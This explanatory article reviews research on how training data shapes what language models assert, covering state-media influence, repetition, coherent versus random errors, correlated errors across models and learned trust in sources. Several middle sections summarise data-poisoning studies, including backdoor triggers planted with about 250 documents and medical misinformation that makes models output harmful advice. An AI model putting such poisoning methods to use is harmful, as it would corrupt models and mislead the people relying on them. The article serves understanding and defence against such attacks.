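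The sixth study extends the comparison to 37 countries, each home to at least 70% of the speakers of its main language. Waight and colleagues asked four commercial models about each country's politics in English and in the local language. The less free a country's press, the more the local-language answers tended to favour its government. In countries with the freest media, the local-language answers were about as favourable as the English ones or slightly more critical.

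This evidence is correlational, and countries with less press freedom differ from other countries in many ways, including how much independent text they put online. The pattern held in several checks, such as using other measures of media freedom and asking about the United States and China in each language to see whether the language itself favoured governments. The team did not trace state text into the training data for the 37 countries, so the explanation relies on the Chinese case.

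The companies had essentially retired the audited models by the time the paper appeared, so the researchers repeated the work with newer models, including GPT-5.5, and added DeepSeek and Grok. *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*, published in Good Authority, describes this rerun. The main results held. Across 38 countries, the correlation between press freedom and pro-government answers was −0.89. Newer models also completed the state phrases at substantially higher rates, although larger models memorise more text of every kind. The rerun covered the phrase test and the comparisons between Chinese and English and between countries, so it strengthens the correlational evidence more than the causal evidence.

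A smaller audit in the paper's supplement is closer to the herb example. The researchers collected 1,128 official timings for childhood vaccine doses in 59 countries, then asked three models, in each country's main language, at what age a child should receive the dose. In every language, the most common answer was the American timing. The researchers then looked only at the 487 timings that differ from the American one. They estimate that GPT-4o gave the national timing 16.8% of the time for a country that is home to 98% of its language's speakers, compared with 8% for a country that is home to 60%.

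All of these schedules are official, so looking more authoritative does not explain why the American one dominates. It is probably more common in the training data, although the researchers did not count how often each schedule appears. They expect an institution's influence to be greatest when it produces a lot of text, words its main ideas consistently, and writes in a language with little other text and few speakers elsewhere.

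### One-sided training and mixed corpora

One of Nature's referees objected that commercial corpora mix state articles with neutral and critical text, whereas Llama was given almost nothing but propaganda. Waight and colleagues replied that state wording is not a small part of the text on sensitive subjects. They also pointed to the versions trained on other Chinese text, and to the post-training that followed training on the state articles. These are fair points, but each version still received only one kind of text at a time. The experiment shows that state articles can shift a model's answers, but it doesn't measure how far they would shift them when mixed with opposing accounts. The researchers acknowledge that only a developer could test this directly.

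Training order is a related problem. Llama saw the Chinese articles after everything else in its pretraining, and later text tends to have more influence. Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, continued training eight models on 1,000 false statements per country, such as "The capital of France is Berlin". In direct tests, the models then preferred the false capital to the true one at least 95.8% of the time. The models' original corpora almost certainly contained far more than 1,000 statements that Paris is the capital, so recent repetition outweighed older repetition, and a running total over all of training cannot explain the result. In ordinary pretraining, where a claim's supporters and critics appear throughout the corpus, neither side would have the advantage of coming later.

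The same experiment also tested whether a model uses the answers it gives when asked directly. Tian and Rizoiu built a guessing game in which a fixed program chose a capital from the model's answers to a series of yes-or-no questions. The program chose the false capital only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often after training on false statements than after equivalent training on true ones. Repetition had almost completely changed the model's answer to the direct question, but had much less effect on its answers to less direct questions.

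Their second experiment used a more mixed set of texts. During Australia's 2019–20 bushfires, Facebook posts claimed that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 people for arson. In fact, 183 people had faced legal action, and police had charged 24 over fires they allegedly lit on purpose. The researchers trained a model on neutral text mixed with 100 misleading passages, which made up 1.76% of the total. They then asked it for summaries, opinions and public briefings about the fires. Across three training runs, 15 of 36 answers asserted that people had been arrested for arson, compared with one of 36 after training on neutral text alone and three of 36 after training on corrected versions of the posts.

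A small amount of false text in the training data can therefore affect answers. The number of false answers ranged from two to eight out of 12 per run, and fewer than half of the 15 false answers gave the figure of 183, so the model had learned the story more reliably than its details. However, the 950 surrounding documents were neutral and did not contradict the 50 posts, so the experiment did not test how a model weighs a false claim against a larger number of documents that dispute it.

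*Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (Alber and colleagues, 2025) reports the most worrying result for health advice. When medical misinformation made up 0.001% of the training tokens, models became more likely to produce harmful medical text than models trained without it. Tian and Rizoiu note that the harm was assessed through blinded clinical review. The result shows that a minority of false documents can do damage even when the false claim is far from becoming the usual answer. This is consistent with the cross-entropy calculation, in which a claim in 5% of documents keeps a probability of 0.05 and will sometimes appear when a chatbot samples its answers.

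### Share or absolute count

In the 5.93 trillion tokens of Olmo 3's final mix, 0.001% would be about 59 million tokens, or some 740 books of 80,000 tokens each. Larger corpora offer some protection if the effect depends on the share of false text, because it takes more false text to reach the same percentage. But if the effect depends on the absolute count, a few hundred documents could matter in a corpus of any size.

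*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) gives the clearest evidence that the number of documents matters. Researchers pretrained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters on corpora containing a few documents designed to make the model misbehave when given a particular cue. At every size, 250 documents were enough, but 100 were not. The larger models trained on much more ordinary text, so the 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training tokens and only 0.00016% of the largest model's, yet they worked just as well.

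That finding does not carry over directly to a disputed medical claim. Ordinary text hardly ever contains such a cue, so the 250 documents had almost no competition. In the cross-entropy calculation, only documents in which the same question arises affect the answer's probability. The 1,000 documents about the remedy therefore give a probability of 0.95 whether the rest of the corpus holds a million documents or a billion, provided that the model learns from them at all. The count may decide whether the model learns a claim, while the share among documents on the topic decides how probable the model finds it relative to rival claims. A herb would resemble the rare cue if 250 sellers' pages were the only text about it, but not if there were also 5,000 accurate pages.

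The rest of the corpus can still affect whether a model learns a claim. *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (2025) reports abrupt thresholds in how much models learn as the model grows and as the relevant text takes up more of the mixture. How often a fact must appear to be learned also depends on the model's size. One plausible reason is that a model has limited capacity and reduces its loss more by learning common material first. A small model might then learn almost nothing from sellers' pages that a large one would absorb, so the larger model would learn more about obscure topics but also be more exposed to poor text about them.

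Examples can also have a stronger effect when they make up a smaller share of the training data. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) describes fine-tuning experiments that taught models an odd habit, such as replying in German to a particular name, with varying amounts of ordinary text around the altered examples. When the total size of the training set was fixed, the habit first became more common as the altered share grew, and then less common. Some dilution could therefore strengthen the habit, but too much weakened it again when there were few altered examples. Fine-tuning on a habit is different from pretraining on facts, but the result suggests that a smaller share isn't always safer.

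Extra copies also bring diminishing returns. In one experiment for *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026), researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter model on documents supporting 40 false facts. The model accepted the facts 8% of the time with one document per fact and 28% with 100, but only 32% with 500. Even then, it usually did not accept them, although every new document about them supported the falsehood.

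### Falsehoods that models resist

The view that repetition decides does not easily explain that resistance. *Believe It or Not* (2025) found that models resist a falsehood more when it is less plausible. Researchers trained models on up to 40,000 synthetic documents per false claim, each about 500 tokens long. Models typically began to treat a claim as true after 2,000 to 10,000 documents, but the most outlandish claims needed more. Counting the documents for and against each claim would not predict that difference.

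A defender of the view can answer that indirect evidence also affects what a model learns. The claim that a herb cures every infection within an hour conflicts with many ordinary descriptions of illness, even if none of them mentions the herb. An implausible claim would then need more copies because more text contradicts it. This answer is reasonable, but it makes the view harder to test, since nobody can easily count every document that bears on a claim. It also gives up part of the original position, because if consistency with other text matters, a model won't necessarily learn the most frequent statement about a topic.

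Chatbots also reject many famous myths, but this is weaker evidence against the view than it seems. Much of what people write about a famous myth debunks it, so a popular belief can still be a minority view in written text. Post-training may also have taught the chatbot to reject the myth. The obscure herb has sellers but few people debunking their claims, so a model's success with famous myths is little evidence of how it would handle the herb. A more serious counterexample would be a false claim that appears more often than its corrections in a public corpus such as Olmo 3's, but that the model rejects in a closed-book answer before any post-training.

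## The view that scattered errors lose to the truth

Accurate accounts of a subject tend to agree because they describe the same facts, while inaccurate accounts can be wrong in many different ways. A model might therefore give the true answer even when most of the text on the topic is wrong.

The idea is older than language models. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification*, some philosophers follow C. I. Lewis in comparing coherent beliefs to agreeing witnesses in court, who together can justify a verdict that none of them could justify alone. Two objections to this argument also apply to training data. First, a false system of beliefs can be as coherent as a true one. Second, as Roche notes in *Witness agreement and the truth-conduciveness of coherentist justification*, agreement alone does not make a story more likely to be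 true, because each witness needs some credibility to begin with.

### How a minority can win

Suppose 100 books give a maximum daily dose for the herb. Thirty give the right dose, and the other 70 are split evenly among ten wrong ones. A model that matches these proportions, as the cross-entropy calculation predicts, assigns a probability of 0.30 to the right dose and 0.07 to each wrong one. The chatbot will be right every time if it always outputs the most probable answer, but wrong 70% of the time if it samples answers in proportion to their probabilities.

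*Transcendence* (2024) proves a version of this result for a source that is correct apart from random errors. A model trained on that source can be more accurate than the source if its temperature, the setting that controls how randomly it picks its output, is low enough. Abreu, Zhang and colleagues tested the idea on invented facts in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (2025). They simulated 100 writers who each knew only 20% of the facts and made independent errors about the rest. A model trained on their writing was right more than 80% of the time when it gave its most probable answer, but only about as often as the writers when it sampled at a temperature of 1. Abreu and colleagues also warn that non-experts often share misconceptions, which would not cancel out.

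All of this is consistent with the view that repetition determines which answer a model gives, because the right dose is also the most common single answer. The two views conflict only if a model gives a true answer more probability than that answer's share of the text.

### An experiment with equal counts

Krestnikov tested this view. A program wrote 5,000 problems in arithmetic, factoring, equation solving and differentiation, each with one correct and one incorrect worked solution. In one corpus, the errors were random slips, such as simplifying 3(2x + 5) − 4x to 2x + 11 instead of 2x + 15. In another, every error of a given type came from a single false rule, such as a(b + c) = ab + c, which turns the same expression into 2x + 5. Krestnikov trained models of 3.5 million to 86 million parameters from scratch on these corpora, and later ran similar experiments on models of up to 3.08 billion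 parameters.

The obvious test is to check whether a model assigns more probability to the right solution than to the wrong one, but this misleads when a problem has several possible errors. Suppose it has four. A model that has learned how often solutions are wrong, but cannot predict the particular error, assigns 0.5 to the right answer and 0.125 to each wrong one. The right answer then beats any single error by four to one, even though the model has only matched frequencies. Krestnikov's measure adds up all the possible errors instead:

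share = P(correct) / [P(correct) + P(false₁) + P(false₂) + … + P(falseₙ)]

In the example, the share is 0.5/(0.5 + 4 × 0.125) = 0.5. It would also be 0.5 if the model had memorised the one error in the corpus and assigned it the other 0.5. A model that assigned 0.6 to the right answer and 0.1 to each error would have a share of 0.6. A share above 0.5 therefore means the right answer has more probability than its frequency can explain.

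The table gives the results as percentages, so 50% means no preference. The random-error problems had 12 possible errors on average.

| Parameters | Correct answer against all possible random errors | Correct answer against the one random error in the corpus | Correct answer against a coherent error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 18.6% | 65.5% | 43.5% |
| 12 million | 31.6% | 76.0% | 45.8% |
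| 26 million | 44.1% | 80.3% | 46.4% |
| 86 million | 59.0% | 77.6% | 48.8% |

At 86 million parameters, the correct answer had a nine-point advantage over random errors. Counting only the error in the corpus would have tripled that advantage and suggested a preference for truth at every size, but the full measure shows no preference below 86 million. The very low scores of the smallest models do not mean that they favoured errors. A 3.5-million-parameter model trained only on correct solutions still gave the right answer a share of just 64.1% on a related set of problems, because it spread probability over answers it had never seen. That spread could hide a small preference for truth. In a second corpus, which did not pair every problem with both solutions, the advantage appeared at 12 million parameters and reached 59.4% at 86 million.

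Against a coherent error, the correct answer had no advantage at any of these model sizes. It scored slightly below 50% mainly because the false solutions were a little shorter, and shorter text tends to be more probable. On problems where the solutions were equally long, it scored 49.3% at 86 million parameters.

Random errors were also underrepresented relative to their frequency when they were in the majority. With four random errors for every correct solution, matching frequencies would give the correct answer a 20% share, but its share at 86 million parameters was 36.1%, or 31.4% among problems with solutions of equal length. When coherent errors outnumbered correct solutions four to one, however, the smallest model assigned the false solution a higher probability in 90% of pairs.

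### Errors that a model can predict

Random and coherent errors differ in how well a model can predict them from the problem. To study this, Krestnikov built another corpus in which each false answer added a number from a fixed list of ten to a product. The last digit of one number in the problem determined which of the ten to add, a pattern that a model could learn. The table gives the correct answer's share, again measured against all the possible random errors, except in the row for one false rule, where each problem had only one possible error:

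| How the corpus chose the error | 474 million parameters | 3.08 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 54.9% | 56.6% |
| By one false rule | 49.9% | 49.3% |
| By a digit in the problem | 43.4% | 43.7% |

The correct answer lost its advantage once the model could learn which error to expect, but the model did not necessarily come to favour the false answer. At 474 million parameters, the correct answer still had 65.1% of the probability when compared only with the specific error in the corpus. The low share in the table comes from probability that the model assigned to other errors, and may mean only that the model was less sure of its arithmetic.

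Krestnikov began with a more ambitious explanation, that models favour the truth because it is easier to compress. Minimising the training loss is equivalent to finding the shortest encoding of the text. A model can store a coherent system as one rule, but has to memorise random errors one by one. If this explained the results, a model should give a false rule less probability relative to the truth when the rule takes more information to store.

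Two tests failed to show that truth's advantage grows with the complexity of the false system. In the first, increasing the number of competing false rules from one to ten raised the correct answer's win rate against a single error from 47% to 90%, but its share against all the errors fell from 47.9% to 38.7%. The second test used one false rule and increased the number of constants it needed from one to 64. At 86 million parameters, the correct answer's share against the single error in the corpus rose from 55.6% to 71.8%, while its share against all possible errors fell from 55.6% to 51.3%. In both tests, the apparent gain came from the model spreading its probability over more errors, and Krestnikov withdrew the claim.

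The second test also produced an exception. The simplest false rule added the same number to the first product in every problem and left the later steps correct. Although the rule was perfectly consistent, it lost to the truth by 55.6% to 44.4%, so consistency alone does not always protect an error. Krestnikov has no tested explanation for this result.

### From mathematics to ordinary text

Krestnikov also altered 20,000 Wikipedia paragraphs, replacing names, dates and numbers with others of the same type. The replacements were random in one version and followed a fixed list in the other, where every "France" became "Japan" and every "Paris" became "Tokyo". Models trained on equal amounts of original and altered text then ranked the paragraphs in 2,000 unseen pairs.

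These results use pair accuracy, the proportion of pairs in which the model gives the true paragraph a higher probability than one altered version. With consistent replacements, pair accuracy was 45.9% to 48.7%, so the model did not favour the true paragraph. With random replacements it was 69.5% to 71.5%, but that cannot show a preference for truth, because a typical paragraph had eight replacements, which allow so many false versions that a model that only matched frequencies would rank the true paragraph above a single false one in nearly every comparison. The share measure did not help either, because even a model trained only on true text gave the correct version a share of just 5.6% on paragraphs with a single name and about 2,800 possible replacements.

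The evidence that models favor the truth over random errors when both appear equally often therefore comes entirely from synthetic mathematics. One researcher ran all the experiments, on models far smaller than those behind commercial chatbots. Model design may also matter, since a 413-million-parameter model of an older type scored only 51.2% against random errors. The result for coherent errors has broader support because it held for both mathematics and Wikipedia text.

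### Doctrines and careless mistakes

A fringe doctrine is a coherent error. If a healer teaches that bitter plants cure every infection, anyone who knows this can predict what the healer's followers will write about a bitter herb. If accurate books are only as common as the doctrine's books, Krestnikov's experiments give little reason to expect a model to favor the truth, and if accurate books are rarer, the model will probably favor the doctrine.

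Conflict with other text may weaken a doctrine, as it may an implausible claim. When Krestnikov added steps that checked false solutions against other kinds of mathematics, the correct solution won 60.5% of pairs at 86 million parameters, compared with 51.4% without the checks. These figures are also pair accuracy, so part of the gain may be an artefact.

The view fits careless books better, but whether it holds depends on the question. Independent mistakes can scatter on "How much of the herb is safe?" because there are many wrong answers. "Does it cure bladder infections?" has only one, so all the books that get it wrong give the same answer, whatever led to each mistake. If 70 of 100 books wrongly answer yes, the correct answer is in the minority.

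### Books written by the same model

Books under different authors' names may not make independent mistakes if the same language model wrote them. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, measured this with 529 questions that asked for rough numerical estimates. They collected 2.51 million answers from 15 models. Across the questions, the errors of two answers from the same model had a correlation of 0.906, where 1 would mean that they always rose and fell together. For two different models, the correlation was 0.591. A standard formula converts a correlation ρ among N answers into an equivalent number of independent answers:

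N / [1 + (N − 1)ρ]

Thirty answers from one model are therefore worth about 1.1 independent answers, and 30 from different models are worth about 1.7. Averaging 30 answers from the same model typically reduced its error by only 1.7%. The correlations don't explain why the models err together, which could be due to similar training text or misleading questions.

Models also tend to choose the same wrong option in multiple-choice tests. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that when two models both missed a question, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time on one leaderboard (33% by chance) and 42% of the time on another (13% by chance). Agreement was higher between more accurate models and between models from the same company. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that missed a question chose the same wrong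 option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. For 98.4% of questions, at least one model was right.

Some of this agreement may come from bad tests. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) describes a question that all 37 models appeared to get wrong in the same way because the test was faulty. Such faults are unlikely to explain rates as high as those in the Colombian study, but they mean raw agreement figures overstate shared error.

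Using models from several companies would not necessarily make the books' mistakes independent. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), models judged which of two responses was better. The errors of leading models from different companies had a correlation of 0.42, about the same as the 0.40 between versions of Google's Gemini. The correlation between leading models and smaller open ones was only 0.07. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) used the internal activity of 15 open models to classify claims as true or false. Pairing models from different families reduced the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the proportion of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With a second method of reading the models' activity, that proportion rose slightly.

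When models have to invent details freely, their errors scatter much more. Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, asked ten commercial models for academic references. Only 16.5% of the titles given by a single model matched a real work, compared with 87.4% of those given by two models and 95.6% of those given by three or more. Invented titles also varied between attempts by the same model. Of the titles that appeared in only one of three attempts, 28.6% were real, compared with 88.9% of those that appeared at least twice. Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, found a similar pattern in code. Five models invented 2,282 software package names, but all five invented the same name in only 104 cases.

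Even the things language models make up are not entirely arbitrary. Zhou, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Shared Imagination*, had 13 models write multiple-choice questions about concepts that do not exist and then answer one another's questions. The models chose the intended answer 54% of the time, compared with 25% expected from guessing. The rate rose to 86% when the writing model first made up a passage and based the question on it, even though the answering model never saw the passage.

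Nobody has yet measured shared errors in a set of machine-written herbals. If these findings apply to such books, the books would cite different non-existent studies and might recommend different doses, so those mistakes would partly cancel out. But the claim that the herb cures infections is the kind of expected, attractive answer that models tend to agree on, so it would probably recur from book to book.

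## The view that models learn which kinds of text to trust

Some researchers think language models learn during training to give some kinds of text more credit than others, as human readers do. Readers usually trust a medical textbook more than a sales pitch that makes the same claim, because textbooks have been right about other things. Counting how often a claim appears ignores this difference between sources, and so does the argument that scattered errors cancel out. To test whether models learn the difference, researchers train a model on conflicting statements that are equally common but come from different kinds of source. "Trust" here means only that the model's later answers follow one kind of source more often.

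### Why a source cue is worth learning

Suppose a document answers a yes-or-no question that later documents in the corpus also answer. If documents of that kind agree with later ones 95% of the time, a model that learns from the first document can lower its average cross-entropy loss on each later answer from 0.693 to 0.199 nats. If they agree 70% of the time, it can lower the loss only to 0.611. Learning from the more reliable kind therefore reduces the loss six times as much.

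The saving depends on agreement with other text, whether or not that text is true, and it doesn't guarantee that training will produce the habit. Training directly rewards a model for using a cue to predict the rest of the same document. The view also requires a document with a good cue to change the model's parameters so that the document's claims are more likely to appear in a later closed-book answer, when the cue is gone. The loss on that document does not reward this. Schuster and colleagues varied the source names given to a model, which tests only how it reacts to a cue in the prompt.

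### An experiment with meaningless tags

Krasheninnikov and colleagues looked for the stronger effect in 2023, using cues that meant nothing before the experiment. They fine-tuned Pythia, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters, on text about 4,000 famous people, most of whom they renamed with random strings. Some documents were "definitions", each containing a six-character tag, an alias and a real name. For example, "qwerty xyz Cleopatra" means that xyz is Cleopatra. Other documents contained questions and answers about the aliases, such as a question about what xyz did, with the answer "Queen".

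The fine-tuning had two stages. In stage one, definitions with one tag always matched the questions and answers, while definitions with the other tag never did. For example, a definition with the unreliable tag might say that abc was Socrates when the answers about abc described someone else. Each tag appeared on definitions of about 1,000 people. Stage two contained only definitions, including those of about 320 new people for each tag. Nothing in that stage rewarded the model for learning more from either tag, yet it later answered questions about the new people better if their definitions had carried the tag that had been reliable in stage one.

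The team calls this implicit meta-learning, meaning that the model learns how to learn although nobody designed the training to teach it that. The differences were small but statistically significant across 20 runs. They first became noticeable in models with 1 billion parameters and increased with model size, which the team expected because the task relies on facts about famous people that small models may not know. The effect also appeared in Llama 2 and two other model families, but it disappeared when the real name came before the alias.

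The researchers also tested tags that were less than perfectly reliable. When each tag was right half the time, the model ignored the tags and learned the definitions that matched the other text. When the good tag was right 95% of the time and the bad tag was wrong 95% of the time, the model learned wrong definitions with the good tag better than right definitions with the bad tag. It did so even though questions and answers in the same training data contradicted those wrong definitions and supported the right ones. A model can therefore learn a false claim from a source that is rarely wrong, even when correct text is available.

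In stage two, the researchers also gave some people a third tag that the model had never seen. When asked directly for the person behind an alias, the model did better with the new tag than with the reliable one. Stage one may have taught the model to discount the unreliable tag rather than to favor the reliable one. But when the researchers combined the two stages, the model learned more from the reliable tag than from the new one, and they say they are unsure why the results differed. If the first result applies more widely, models would not discount a new kind of text, which would be worrying for any topic suddenly filled with a new kind of machine-written book.

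Krasheninnikov and colleagues offer two possible mechanisms. Each document pushes the model's parameters in some direction, and if a definition pushes them in much the same direction as the related questions and answers, learning the definition will also improve the answers. The team found that these two directions were more similar when the definition had the reliable tag, even for people the model had not yet been trained on. Alternatively, the model may store the two kinds of definition differently and learn to use only one kind. When definitions had the standard word order, a simple classifier could not tell from the model's internal activity which tag had introduced an alias, so the model probably doesn't recall the tag and then use it to determine whether to rely on the definition.

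### Trust through agreement

*Taken out of context* (Berglund, Stickland and colleagues, 2023) used sources that resemble newspapers more than random tags do. Two invented news outlets, TechNews and BusinessNews, gave conflicting descriptions of 60 invented chatbots. For 40 of the chatbots, the training text also contained descriptions with no named source, which agreed with one outlet or the other. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on this text and asked it to describe the remaining 20 chatbots, for which the text contained only the two conflicting reports.

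When the unattributed descriptions always agreed with TechNews, the model gave the TechNews version 98% of the time. The figure was 100% when they agreed in 90% of cases and 92% when they agreed in 75%. A model that matched the outlet's record would have given the TechNews version only 75% of the time in the last case, but this model nearly always gave the version from the outlet with the better record. It also gave the TechNews version 60% of the time when neither outlet had a better record, so a little of the preference may have had another cause.

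This test required the model only to recall a description. Berglund and colleagues also tested whether the model would behave as the more reliable outlet had described, for example by replying in German, but the early results were inconclusive. It may be easier for a model to learn to repeat the more reliable source than to learn to act on what that source reports.

In *Formality is Favored*, Li, Cao and colleagues varied how much other text supported each of two invented groups of newspapers. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on biographies of invented people, attributing conflicting versions to the two groups. For some people, the training text also included unattributed biographies that agreed with one version or the other, in ratios from five-to-five to nine-to-one. For the people in the test, it included only the two newspaper versions, so neither had more support.

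With a five-to-five split, the model preferred each group of newspapers about half the time. As the split became more uneven, the model increasingly preferred the newspapers that had agreed with the majority about other people. At nine-to-one, this preference grew with repeated passes through the data and levelled off by the tenth pass. The model could also learn a cue that required comparing numbers. In one version, every biography came from a publication called Global News, and the only sign of reliability was whether the volume number was above or below 1,000.

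These results are evidence against the simplest version of the view that repetition decides which claims a model prefers. The two versions of each test person's life appeared equally often, so their frequency could not explain the model's preference. Neither version was true, because all the people were invented. But the preference still depended on frequency indirectly, because the model learned to trust the newspapers from their agreement with most of the other text about different people. If a conspiracy theory dominates the text on several topics, the same process could teach a model to trust the outlets that spread it. Krasheninnikov and colleagues similarly warn about conspiracy theories and common misunderstandings that seem consistent.

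### Style and spelling

Models already have preferences from pretraining before these experiments begin. *Formality is Favored* made seven comparisons of such preferences, including the one in which the model favoured newspaper style over novel style. The conflicting biographies covered 1,000 invented people and differed in five details: date of birth, place of birth, university, field of study and employer. Each person had five biographies in each style. The score is the share of test statements for which the model favoured the first style listed.

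| Comparison | Average score | Range across the five details |
|---|---|---|
| Newspaper and novel | 63.9% | 55.0% to 80.1% |
| Scientific report and novel | 61.8% | 53.4% to 75.5% |
| Newspaper and social media | 60.7% | 52.5% to 77.6% |
| Good and poor spelling | 59.5% | 48.1% to 74.5% |
| Scientific report and social media | 59.1% | 54.3% to 76.0% |
| Newspaper and scientific report | 50.3% | 48.3% to 55.5% |
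| Social media and novel | 50.2% | 45.8% to 54.7% |

The model preferred formal styles to informal ones but showed little preference between two formal or two informal styles. Much of the preference came from birth dates, which had the highest score in each of the first five rows. Without them, the newspaper's average score against the novel falls from 63.9% to 59.9%, and the score for good spelling falls to 55.7%. On questions about a person's field of study, the model showed no preference for the correctly spelled biography, even though the misspelled version might contain errors like "hiyer edukashun".

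The newspaper version still won 64.8% of the time when Li and colleagues rewrote the test statements in the style of a novel. The original statements were short and plain, which might have favoured the newspaper version simply because they resembled it. Even when there was no conflicting version, the model learned formal biographies faster.

The preference for newspapers over social media increased with size among the Pythia models, reaching 77.3% at 6.9 billion parameters. Two Chinese models of about 7 billion parameters scored 57.2% and 60.1% on a Chinese version of the test. Size alone therefore does not determine how strong the preference is, and the researchers suggest that differences in pretraining text and methods could explain the variation.

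A little further training can remove the preference. The researchers added unattributed biographies that agreed equally often with the newspaper and novel versions, and the newspaper's advantage disappeared. When nine in ten agreed with the novel, the model came to prefer novels. This supports the idea that agreement with other text creates such preferences, but it does not show that this happened during pretraining. Showing that would require pretraining models on corpora that differ only in how reliable each style is, which Li and colleagues ruled out because of the cost.

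All these experiments date from 2023 or 2024 and used artificial text to fine-tune models far less capable than current ones. Later work has mostly looked at related questions, such as how a model represents truth internally and how warnings attached to training text affect it.

### Truthful and untruthful writers

If reliable writers have something in common, a model can learn which to trust without a separate record for every outlet. Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023) suggest in *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* that models group writers into "personas" based on shared features, such as a formal style and agreement on certain facts. A model that recognised a writer as part of a truthful persona could then expect accurate statements from that writer even on a topic where it had never seen their work.

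The team tested this on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. They fine-tuned Alpaca, an early chatbot based on Meta's LLaMA, on true answers to 80% of the questions and tested it on the rest, where the facts in the training answers should not have helped. An automatic judge rated 74.4% of its answers truthful, up from 39.0% before fine-tuning. Training on false answers instead lowered the figure to 9.8%. Human raters judged fewer answers truthful, but the pattern was the same, with 31.7% before fine-tuning, 58.0% after training on true answers and 6.7% after training on false ones.

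Some of the improvement on TruthfulQA may come from the model just learning to answer "no", which the researchers acknowledge can raise scores because many of the questions assume something false. On a separate set of 83 misconceptions, training on true answers raised the score only from 54.2% to 59.4%, which is within the margin of error. Training on false answers lowered it to 30.7%. The experiment is therefore better evidence that a model can learn a general habit of repeating misconceptions than that it can learn to avoid them generally.

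Joshi and colleagues also found that the model's internal activity before it wrote anything could be used to predict whether its answer would be truthful. The predictions were better than chance, but scored only about 65% on a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms. The researchers think the signal reflects the style of the question or a false assumption in it. If so, a question about a herb's power to "cleanse" the bladder may be more likely to get an answer in the style of a herbal than a question about clinical trials.

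To find out where such groupings come from, the team trained a small model from scratch on sums by invented writers. Each operation had a true and a false meaning, so the same symbol applied to 3 and 2 might give 5 (addition) or 1 (subtraction). In one version, two of the four writers were usually right about every operation, and the other two were usually wrong. In another, each writer was right about a different set of operations. The model could extend a writer's truthfulness to unfamiliar operations only in the first version. On this account, for such groupings to form, a corpus must contain writers who are reliable on many subjects and have something recognisable in common.

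Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, give a mathematical version of this argument. Imagine passages that each contain two facts, such as France's capital and Churchill's nationality. With probability ρ, both facts are correct. Otherwise, both are random picks from a very long list. A model that has memorised the correct facts can use the first one to tell whether the second is likely to be correct. If it does not, it has to divide its probability between the correct answer and everything else on the list. The average cost of this hedging, in bits, is

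H(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ).

The entropy of whether a passage is true or false is 1 bit when half the passages are true, but only 0.08 bits when 99% are. A model therefore gains much less from distinguishing true passages from false ones when few are false.

When Ravfogel and colleagues trained small models on such passages, the models first memorised the facts and only later developed an internal signal that separated true passages from false ones. They became more confident about the second fact in a passage when the first was true. In these experiments, "truth" means whatever is most common in the training data for each subject. If most of the text about a herb is wrong, the correct statement would look false to the model.

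The argument also assumes that false statements appear together in ordinary text. As evidence, the researchers cite news articles in which annotators labelled events as certainly true or certainly false. Two events in the same article were both labelled "certainly false" 0.09% of the time, about twice the rate expected by chance. But such labels generally record whether an article presents an event as having happened, so "false" can mean that a reporter wrote that a merger did not take place. These denials may cluster even if errors do not. It is still plausible that errors cluster, since a writer who thinks the moon landing was a hoax is more likely than most to doubt that the Earth is round.

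### Trust in a data void

A habit that helps on most topics can do harm on topics where most of the text is poor. Suppose, purely for illustration, that across a whole corpus, reference-style text is right about yes-or-no questions 95% of the time and casual text 70% of the time. Suppose also that six reference-style books wrongly state that the herb cures bladder infections, and one forum post correctly states that it does not.

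A reader who knew only these rates, and had no other reason to favour either answer, could calculate the odds. Each book would be 0.95/0.05, or 19, times as likely to state that the herb works if it did work as if it didn't. The post favours the other answer by 0.70/0.30, or about 2.33. If the six books are independent witnesses, the odds in favour of the false claim are

19⁶ / 2.33 ≈ 20 million to 1.

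If the books all copied one source, or came from one language model with the same prompt, they should count as a single piece of evidence. The odds then fall sharply to 19/2.33, or about 8 to 1, but they still favour the wrong answer. It would take four independent posts to outweigh one book.

Removing copies would therefore solve only part of the problem, because the 95% figure comes from topics where reference-style text is usually good. If such books were right only 30% of the time about obscure herbs, a single book would count as evidence against its own claim, and the odds would favour the post by about 5 to 1. But a model could learn this lower rate only from reliable text that contradicted the books, and the topic is a data void because it lacks such text.

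A real model does not carry out this calculation, and the preferences for formal writing in Li and colleagues' experiments were far too weak to produce odds of millions to one. The example shows the direction of the error but not its likely size. In the experiment with 95% reliable tags, the model erred in the same direction, learning wrong statements with a good tag better than right statements with a bad one.

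Machine-written herbals also do well on the cues that these models favour. They have few spelling mistakes, and a language model can write in the tone of a handbook as easily as in that of a forum post. Style was probably a better guide to reliability when writing formal prose took some education and effort.

The view's supporters reasonably answer that a model need not treat all reference-style text alike. The herbals cover many familiar plants, some of which have plenty of good text written about them. If medical sources contradict the books on echinacea, the model might learn to distrust books with cure stories and praise from unknown herbalists, then extend that distrust to what they say about the obscure herb. The TechNews experiment suggests that models can learn such distinctions between named outlets from only 40 examples.

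Whether a model learns to distrust the herbals depends on what else they contain. A book that correctly describes chamomile as a common herbal tea, along with hundreds of other harmless facts, is mostly accurate, and its errors may be mainly in claims that nobody checks. Developers can make sources easier to tell apart by adding web addresses to the training text, but a book from an unknown publisher would have no useful address.

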